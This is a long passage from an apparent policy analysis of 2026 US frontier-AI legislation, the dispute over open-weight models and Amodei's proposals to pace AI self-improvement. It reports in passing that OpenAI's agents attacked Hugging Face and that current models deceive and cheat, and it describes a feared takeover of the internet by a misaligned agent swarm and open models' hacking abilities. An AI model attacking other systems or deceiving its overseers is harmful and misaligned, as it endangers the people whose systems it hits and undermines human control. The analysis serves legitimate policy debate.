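These terms are much better than those of the order against Fable 5. Under the bill, Anthropic could have applied for a hearing, seen the information officials relied on, and made the secretary justify the order. A developer would still have no ordinary route to court until the order became final, though it could bring a constitutional challenge. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so they could have ended before a judge reviewed the evidence.

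The bill doesn't require independent confirmation either. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary may also act alone, without the agreement of Commerce's under secretary for AI security. Requiring a written outside assessment before a final order would fix this without slowing the first response.

One clause of the bill addresses marginal risk. Information from a model doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can find it in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A company therefore could not use this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gave the same answer, which was Anthropic's main argument in defence of Fable 5. The rule prevents the drift that comes from comparing each new model with the last one. It could also let the secretary suspend one company's model while equally capable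 competing models stayed on sale, unless the secretary issued orders against them too.

Federal officials could lawfully limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency procedure. This would rule out another improvised export order on that ground, but an official who gave a different reason, such as ordinary espionage, might still avoid the procedure.

The secretary also could not use the emergency power against a dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The bill lets Commerce raise its compute and money thresholds, but only Congress could lower them as training became more efficient. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. Newsom raised the same objection to SB 1047. It is a stronger objection to an emergency power, which should be available against any dangerous model, than to a duty to publish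 reports.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

A stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has been before the Senate since September 2025. Sponsored by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, it would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of these systems would have to give the department their code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that released such a system without taking part in the programme would face a fine of at least $1m a day.

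The bill has no revenue test, so a start-up would enter the same programme as Google. It also sets no pass mark. Developers would have to submit to testing, and the department would use the results to advise Congress on permanent rules, which might include licences. As written, the bill is closer to a compulsory inspection than to drug approval, and far from the superintelligence ban that other members of Congress proposed in 2026. But the department could delay a release by testing slowly, and the delay would most hurt a small company waiting to sell its first product.

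### The dispute over preemption

Supporters of a single federal law say small companies would benefit most because they can least afford to follow 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued at a panel in December that inconsistent requirements are especially expensive for smaller businesses and could drive some services out of certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

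Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says a president cannot abolish state laws by executive order. It said the Federal Trade Commission cannot abolish them either, after the agency proposed a statement in July 2026 that some state laws conflict with federal rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

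The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the Act's targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. California's protection for whistleblowers also seems to fall outside the three areas, which matters because the July bill doesn't protect whistleblowers.

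The preemption clause protects anyone who builds an AI model of any size, even though the federal duties start at 10²⁶ FLOP. A state that shared Newsom's worry about small, specialised models could not require their developers to publish a risk assessment, and no federal rule would require it either. Small developers would gain more from preemption than from any exemption in the bill, but the public would lose the chance to learn from a state that tried something different.

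The bill's timing is another weakness, because it would bar state rules as soon as it became law, while large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to leave state laws in place until the federal replacements are ready. Preemption in the June draft would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. The July version's preemption is narrower but has no end date.

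In November Trahan published an outline of a revision that would leave stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues report that it would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. He may be hard to replace, because the bill needs Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The National Law Review says preemption by Congress is now far less likely and advises companies to maintain their state compliance programmes.

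A federal minimum would leave small developers with the patchwork of state laws that Schruers describes, but the laws on frontier safety are fairly similar. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the same compute and revenue thresholds, and a company that met New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents would also meet California's. State laws differ much more on issues such as children's safety and discrimination, which the FRONTIER Act would mostly leave to the states anyway.

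### Whether uniform rules entrench large firms

The economic argument that regulation entrenches large developers rests on fixed costs. Lawyers and engineers need roughly the same time to write a safety framework whether a company has ten thousand customers or a billion. The expense is trivial for the largest developers, and they might even profit from a rule that drove out smaller competitors, which gives them a motive for regulatory capture.

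CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600bn through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561bn of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA's members would benefit from the policy it supports. More importantly, the figure covers the federal budget and all kinds of state AI laws, so it does not measure what a frontier safety law costs a start-up.

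Suppose, for illustration, that a framework, an annual audit and the staff to manage them cost $5m a year. The FRONTIER Act's large tier starts at $1bn of AI spending over three years, or about $333m a year, so compliance would add 1.5% to the costs of a developer at that threshold. It would add 0.05% for a company spending $10bn a year. It would add 25% for a start-up spending $20m a year, but the start-up would not have to meet these requirements. Even if compliance cost four times as much, it would add only 6% at the threshold.

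The main reply to the entrenchment argument is that a rule that applies only to the largest firms slightly favours everyone else. This is a good reply for the costliest duties. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, says the bill concentrates on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

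Lobbying gives only mixed support to the idea that large developers want regulation in order to shut out competitors. Several of the largest developers fought SB 1047. OpenAI now supports mandatory independent audits, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports, but it changed its position after its own agents had attacked another company and when some regulation looked likely. NetChoice, another technology trade group, objects that the audits and data sharing in the June draft could expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner. If large firms expected audits to crush their competitors, their trade groups would presumably be more supportive of audits.

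Regulatory capture could still occur in the details of the rules, for example if a federal standard copied the monitoring that OpenAI already has. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to write regulations setting minimum standards for safety frameworks. The companies with the most available staff will be able to submit the most detailed comments on those regulations.

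The bill is also hard on growing companies in two ways. After the first year following enactment, a developer that enters the large tier has only 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register. For most violations, the maximum penalty is the same in every tier, so a start-up that failed to publish its model report could owe up to $1m a day, just as Google could. A court would probably set a lower figure, but an investor would have to consider the maximum. Congress could cap fines at a share of revenue, as the EU does for its largest companies, and give developers entering the large tier a year to comply.

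### Three developers

Three hypothetical developers illustrate which legal obligations would apply to whom. A large laboratory trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, earns $20bn a year and spends more than that on AI. A start-up trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for about $125m, and has spent $400m and earned $30m over three years. It then adds a round of reinforcement learning that takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and costs about $28m, bringing the model's total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A university group downloads an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and fine-tunes it for about $8,000.

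| | Large laboratory | Start-up | University group |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed | Every duty, including the annual audit | Every duty, including the annual audit | Exempt |
| SB 53 | Framework, model reports, incident reports | Model reports, incident reports | Probably exempt |
| RAISE Act | Framework, registration, incident reports | Exempt from the main duties | Probably exempt |
| FRONTIER Act | Every duty, including an IVO | Model reports, incident reports | Probably exempt |
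| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Federal testing before release | Federal testing before release | Probably exempt |

Before the extra training, the start-up would have been exempt from all five. Spending the additional $28m would have brought it under every duty in SB 1047, but under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act it has to file only two kinds of report. A cautious founder might still stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company would then have a slightly less capable model, and the government would learn nothing about it.

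The university's legal position should be clearer. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a model's compute includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. The natural reading is that a developer counts only its own training. But if a court added the original company's 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to the university's total, an $8,000 project would make the group a frontier developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would then have to file a report when it published the model, though it could still share the model with other researchers for evaluation.

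SB 1047 was clearer about when fine-tuning a covered model made someone its developer. They had to use at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10m. The EU's one-third rule serves the same purpose. Congress could remove the doubt with a similar provision. Researchers have more reason to want one than to argue over revenue thresholds they will never approach.

### Costs that reach exempt developers

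A rule can still affect an exempt company through its suppliers. Most start-ups build on another company's model, and a developer that must report an incident within 72 hours will want its customers to tell it sooner. It may write that into its contracts, along with a duty to keep records and a right to inspect them. The National Law Review is already advising companies to review who pays for which losses in their agreements with model providers, because Congress may create new liability for AI developers. A five-person start-up usually has to accept such terms, which a large customer could negotiate.

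Auditors are scarce, which could raise prices even for firms that aren't required to hire one. METR needed 11 weeks to answer one question about Anthropic. If seven or eight very large developers each retained an IVO for continuous work, they could employ most of the people able to do it. Companies in the middle tier need auditors with similar expertise, and so might a start-up whose customers want an outside safety report that no law requires. The FRONTIER Act allows for some of this by delaying the IVO duty until at least one licensed verifier has room for a client. It also calls for Congress's audit office to report each year on the market's capacity. It has no such provisions for the ordinary auditors that large developers must hire.

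Small developers can also lose access to the models they depend on. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, every business that had built a product on it had to find a substitute or wait. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last more than twice as long as that shutdown, and with a $10m daily penalty, no developer would keep serving its customers while it contested the order. Those customers have no right to a hearing. An order would automatically cover fine-tuned versions of the model, so a start-up that had adapted it on the developer's servers would lose that work too. The secretary can limit an order to particular uses, and should do so whenever only one use is dangerous.

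Staged access puts small companies at a less visible disadvantage. A small security company without access to Mythos 5 or Astra's advanced cyber abilities must compete against firms that have them. The FRONTIER Act could add to this disadvantage, because a developer that offers a new fine-tuning feature or publishes a model's weights may have to carry out and publish a new risk assessment. Some developers will decide that a feature used mainly by academics isn't worth the paperwork. Regulators could reduce these effects by requiring or paying for research access to restricted models, with the same security checks for university laboratories and banks.

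## The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

Many start-ups and researchers avoid depending on a supplier by downloading open-weight models and running them on computers they control. In July 2026, officials in Washington revived plans to restrict Chinese open-weight models, which are among the best. More than 270 companies and organisations eventually signed a letter against limits on open weights. These models are the hardest case for a limit triggered by evidence, because nobody can recall a model after other people have copied it.

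### Evidence that arrives after release

Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 within hours because it had not published the weights. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that a developer who publishes weights permanently gives up the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control who has access and withdraw the model. People can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

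A limit on an open-weight model therefore has to take effect before release. Regulators of closed models can learn from incidents and newly discovered jailbreaks, but with open weights this information comes when nobody can reverse the release. A test that misses a danger does more harm when the model is open-weight than when it is closed.

Once people can download a model with a dangerous ability, the next model with the same ability adds little risk, so a regulator who allows the first has in practice decided to allow later models with that ability too.

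### The 2024 decision to watch and wait

The US government considered this problem two years before the dispute. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time, but did not rule out restrictions on future models. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, then act if the risks grew, restricting access where necessary.

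This plan can work for open weights if dangerous abilities appear in closed models first, because officials can then decide what to do before an open model has them. But officials have to decide quickly, and somebody must have the power to act.

Only part of the plan has survived. The Trump administration abandoned the Biden-era export controls on model weights in May 2025. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that those controls covered only certain closed models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's August 2026 framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. CAISI still tests leading open models, but the government has published no rule about what evidence would make it act.

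### The proposals in Washington

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. It scored close to the best American models on several benchmarks and cost much less to use. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Kimi's success had revived interest in four measures that officials had considered and dropped the year before:

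- adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence;
- a security advisory to discourage American companies from using the models;
- an executive order that let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open-source models.

The account relies on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to Axios. As described, the measures would have restricted models by country of origin, and none depended on a test showing that a particular model was dangerous. They therefore differ from the usual forms of both industry-wide restrictions and release limits triggered by evidence.

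Officials soon shifted their public argument to intellectual property. They accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended open weights and ordinary distillation, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for covert, industrial-scale copying. Such penalties may deter theft, but they are a poor safety rule because they could apply to a harmless model made by copying and not to a dangerous one trained honestly.

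### The letter of 24 July

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the industry's reply, an open letter that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared in his first post on X. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt says Nvidia put the letter together, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft shepherded it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that it started with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. PPC Land counted 77 organisations by the time Anthropic responded on 27 July, and Microsoft counted more than 270 on 3 August.

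OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but had done so by 27 July. OpenAI's signature is surprising because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported on 22 July that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open weights. Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They concede that developers can't regain control of the weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that many independent researchers will find more flaws than one company can. They ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions.

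That request fits closed models better than open ones. The letter leaves room for an effective trigger if "demonstrated" includes a laboratory test before release, but if it means harm to real victims, the trigger necessarily comes too late. The signatories support evaluation and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but they do not say whether a bad result should ever stop a release.

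Commercial interests help explain who took which side, though they don't determine who is right. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and many other signatories host open models or build products on them. Companies that charge for access to closed models gain if customers cannot download a cheaper substitute. David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

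### Anthropic's position and its critics

In a statement on 27 July, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and considered those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He opposed stopping American businesses from using Chinese models because legitimate businesses are unlikely to carry out attacks. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

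Amodei agreed with the letter about competition and customer control but doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even if everything goes well. He wants tests to settle such questions before release.

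Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, was unconvinced, and wrote in the headline that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". He compares open models to Linux, the free operating system that much of the internet runs on, and expects developers to build the next generation of software on whichever open models are available. If America restricts open models, he argues, developers will build on other countries' models. He also thinks distillation is a form of learning, and considers the industry's complaints about it hypocritical because the industry trained on other people's work. Anthropic paid a large settlement over pirated books. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a similar criticism.

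Masnick also doubts that Moonshot had time to distil Fable 5. It had been publicly available for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 appeared, three in June and 15 in July. Fable 5 is therefore unlikely to have been the basis for all of Kimi K3, though Moonshot could still have used its outputs late in training.

His point about Linux is a good argument against a ban but a weaker one against mandatory tests, which would not restrict most open models. But Anthropic does not say in its statement what should happen to an open model that fails. If a model could pass only with safeguards that its developer could maintain after release, no open model with dangerous abilities could pass, and the rule would ban open models above some level of capability. Anthropic, which would profit from that ban, would then have to defend it on its merits.

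### What people do with open weights

Researchers need open weights partly so that others can repeat their experiments. A company can change or retire a closed model before anyone tries to replicate a study, while a downloaded model stays the same. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, need direct access to the weights. AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research, so a broad restriction would hinder some safety researchers.

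Price matters to researchers and start-ups. At advertised prices, one long run of an AISI hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being Chinese open models. A university group that needed 100 runs would pay about $8,500 with Claude and $119 with DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far in the test. A company can also run an open model without sending its customers' data to the developer.

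There is strong evidence that developers and businesses use these models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Chinese models process about 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than a billion times and are the basis of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. OpenRouter probably attracts price-conscious customers, so its figure is weak evidence about the whole market. Download counts also do not show how many users are scientists.

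Independence became a more pressing reason to favor open weights after the Fable 5 shutdown. French President Emmanuel Macron warned at the G7 summit in June that an American ability to "turn off the switch" would damage American AI companies too. Users value open weights, and regulators fear them, because no government or company can take them back.

Hugging Face gave the letter's supporters their best example. The News reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it said it had to use a Chinese open model in its defence because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies the model as GLM-5.2. It also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The example shows that open models can help a skilled defender when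 restrictions on closed models get in the way. It is weaker evidence about hospitals, which may have nobody to run the model. Developers of closed models could also have solved Hugging Face's problem by giving it access quickly.

### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its index of general ability. AISI measured hacking ability by giving models 70 short tasks, graded from novice to expert, and by asking them to carry out long attacks on simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* used a separate cyber index for the later comparison in the table.

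| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading open models | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The trend in the lag is uncertain too. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025, so the lag has shrunk on its tests. But Epoch's estimate of the lag in general ability rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four.

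The lag in months also depends on how fast closed models improve. If they improved twice as fast and open models stayed eight points behind, the lag would halve to two months. Defenders would have less time, even though the difference in ability would be the same.

Kimi K3's average test results may understate the risk it poses. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 attempts, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Yet it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and an attacker may need only one success. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network with good security would be harder to attack.

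### What a lag of months can buy

The lag gives defenders time if they can use the closed model first. A bank with early access to Mythos 5 could find and fix flaws in its software before an open model of similar ability arrived. Staged access to closed models therefore helps protect people from later open ones if enough defenders get access and finish the repairs.

Defenders may have less time than the lag suggests. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Open-source projects often publish a fix before they ship it to users, so an attacker with a capable model may be able to work backwards from the fix to an exploit. Even a defender who finds a flaw first has to deliver the fix quickly.

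The lag also limits what one country can achieve by restricting open releases, because the protection lasts only until the restriction ends or an equally capable foreign open model appears. Suppose an American company is ready to publish a model's weights in April, but a law makes it wait a year. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable model in July, the law delays attackers by only three months, while the American model stays unreleased for the full year.

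A ban on using foreign models would not close this gap. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* says such a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce against weights that anyone can download. Officials would have more influence over the largest models. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs about 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so most users would need a data centre. A government could require hosts to monitor such models for misuse. But Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year, so this control would weaken over time.

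Restrictions by the country where the developers work could have more effect. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the draft's thresholds include 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. The controls would not cover access through websites and apps, so they would mainly restrict transfers of the technology itself.

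ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters had to start registering transfers immediately, but what counts as exporting a model was less clear. The ministry's list has recently been used mainly to give China leverage over other countries. If Beijing treats publication as an export, the rules could reduce the supply of open models more than any of the American proposals, for reasons that may have little to do with safety.

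### Tests, delays and access for researchers

Because released weights cannot be recalled, the best safeguard is to test a model's capabilities before release. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July, four days before the weights were due, which shows that officials can test a foreign model in time. However, they could run only selected tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they had no power to stop the release. A proper test of an open model should also include versions that the testers have modified, since other people will modify it.

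Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that access to the American market could depend on passing such tests. A Chinese developer that wanted American customers would then have a reason to test a model before publishing it, while it could still withhold it. Criminals could still download a published model that failed. Amodei thinks testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate at least on biological weapons because it would be a victim too.

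As with audits, a short first check would be enough for most small developers, and only models near the most capable open ones would need a full examination. The regulator could skip the full examination if a widely available model already had the same abilities.

A delayed release is a milder option. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3, the subject of Epoch's Firefox results, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company used the time for safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Two weeks is short compared with a lag of six months. A delay would be more useful if it lasted until the most important repairs had reached users, with a maximum length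 so that slow defenders could not postpone a release forever.

If a model is too dangerous to publish, vetted researchers could still study it. A developer might send copies of the weights to approved universities, but a leak of any copy would make the model public. If 50 groups each had an independent 1% chance of losing theirs, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. It would be safer to keep the weights on a secure server and let researchers run their experiments there. This would allow much interpretability research, but researchers would still depend on the developer. Other scientists could repeat the work only while the server stayed available, so developers should promise to keep each version available for several years.

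Researchers would also need a safe harbour, a guarantee that nobody will sue them or close their accounts for good-faith safety testing. A company can offer one for its closed models, and a legislature could protect researchers who modify open models to study their dangers. The guarantee should require researchers to report serious flaws privately and keep dangerous modified versions off public websites. Legal protection alone would not have helped Hugging Face, which needed a model that would do the work. Developers would also have to give researchers fast access to less restricted models. An outside body should hear appeals from researchers who are denied access, since a company may not want to admit those most likely to embarrass it.

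## Proposals to slow or ban development across the industry

Developers subject to licensing or audits are still free to build models as fast as they can, provided the models pass. Some researchers, executives and politicians want to slow all frontier developers or ban the most capable systems. By the end of November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for some industry-wide limit.

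### From a pause to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but training continued. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack other systems, so he thinks researchers could now use the extra time.

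A second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026. Its signatories wanted the world to prepare for a possible slowdown, according to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has also argued for preparing to slow down without yet doing so.

A good practical argument for this position is that a slowdown needs an agreed measure of progress, inspectors whom every company lets in, and legal permission for competitors to talk to each other. These take months to arrange, and little is lost if nobody ever uses them. The difficulty is deciding when to stop preparing and start slowing down. Anthropic has admitted that it once noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened, so a slowdown that waits for clear signs could start late.

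Amodei decided in September that it was time to slow AI development, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR later measured the speedup at Anthropic. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that Anthropic had committed only to the evaluators, and that letting outsiders watch a company does not slow it down.

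### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a five-part federal law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes each part.

- Risk assessments: companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
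- Testing and audits: government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release, a training run or an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Embedded evaluators: every frontier company would have to admit them.
- A speed limit on self-improvement: a company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one.
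- Pacing: a qualified agency, such as CAISI, would set capability thresholds that no company could cross without matching improvements in safety.

The proposal mixes the two approaches. The waiting period would apply in advance to every sufficiently capable model, regardless of test results. The pacing thresholds are closer to an evidence-triggered limit, because a company with good enough safeguards could continue. Amodei does not suggest values for the thresholds.

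Mowshowitz supports most of the list but doubts that it would constrain developers. He writes in thezvi that the leading developers already test their models before release, and that a company could meet a reporting requirement through paperwork alone. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which he takes as evidence that companies will prepare one document for the law and another for real use. His criticism is strongest for the reports. It applies less to the power to stop a training run, which would be sufficient if the government could decide when to use it.

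Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects that decision to involve contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so weak. Anthropic's years of inconclusive tests support him. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. A regulator can count computing power without judging whether a safety argument is convincing. But a cap would hold back useful and harmless research as much as dangerous research, and it would need regular tightening as methods became more efficient.

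### How the waiting period would work

The waiting period is the most original part of Amodei's plan. It restricts one use of a model inside the company, in four steps:

1. A company finishes training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities.
2. For the next 60 to 90 days, the company may not use that model to make future frontier models more capable. It presumably could not have the model write training code or design experiments for its successor.
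3. During that time, researchers may still use the model for safety work, such as improving the tools that monitor it.
4. When the period ends, the company may put the model to work on its successor, unless a qualified agency has lengthened the wait. Amodei would let the agency lengthen it substantially.

The company could continue its research with older models, and it could sell the new one if that model met the law's other requirements.

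Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. The table uses invented figures to show why the comparison fits. It gives the number of generations a company could complete in a year if each model must help build the next and work on the successor cannot start until the wait is over.

| Time to build each generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
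|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 60-day wait cuts the number of generations by a third when each takes 120 days to build, and by about six sevenths when each takes ten. The rule therefore restrains a company least while progress is slow and most if self-improvement greatly speeds it up. A fixed delay before each public release would not have this effect on research inside the company.

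The table overstates the slowdown, because a real company would keep working with its older models and its staff during the wait. Lifland's group accounts for this in a computer model of AI progress and estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

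Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For two weeks after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will use that model for safety and alignment research but not to make later models more capable. Amodei concedes that this is much less than he wants from Congress. Lifland estimates that the policy would postpone the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid automation.

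The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says Anthropic's new offer amounts to slowing to 85 km/h when the driver needs to stop. He assumes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a far more dangerous system. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. But Anthropic will at least learn how to separate safety work from other research, which Congress would need to know before it required a longer wait.

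### AI as an input and AI in charge

Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, distinguishes between AI as an input to research and AI that directs it, but Amodei's rule restricts models by age instead. Its waiting period would bar a scientist from asking a 30-day-old model for help with an experiment on its successor, yet allow a 100-day-old model to run the whole research programme. If AI still mostly assists people, as METR's interviewees said, the wait would mainly restrict work that Ball sees no reason to ban.

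Amodei accepts that self-improvement is a spectrum. He notes that Anthropic and other companies have for years used models for mundane jobs, such as writing code to filter data. He looks for a line between these uses and "full" self-improvement, which he calls "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do".

Ball's rule more closely targets the danger that worries people, but an inspector would struggle to tell whether a company had broken it. If a researcher approved an AI system's proposals at one a minute for five hours, the company could claim that a person had directed the work. A model's age is much easier to check. A law could impose the wait and also require a named person to understand and approve each major change to training. OpenAI would probably prefer Ball's narrower rule on its own, since it would interfere less with current research.

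### Anthropic's training delay

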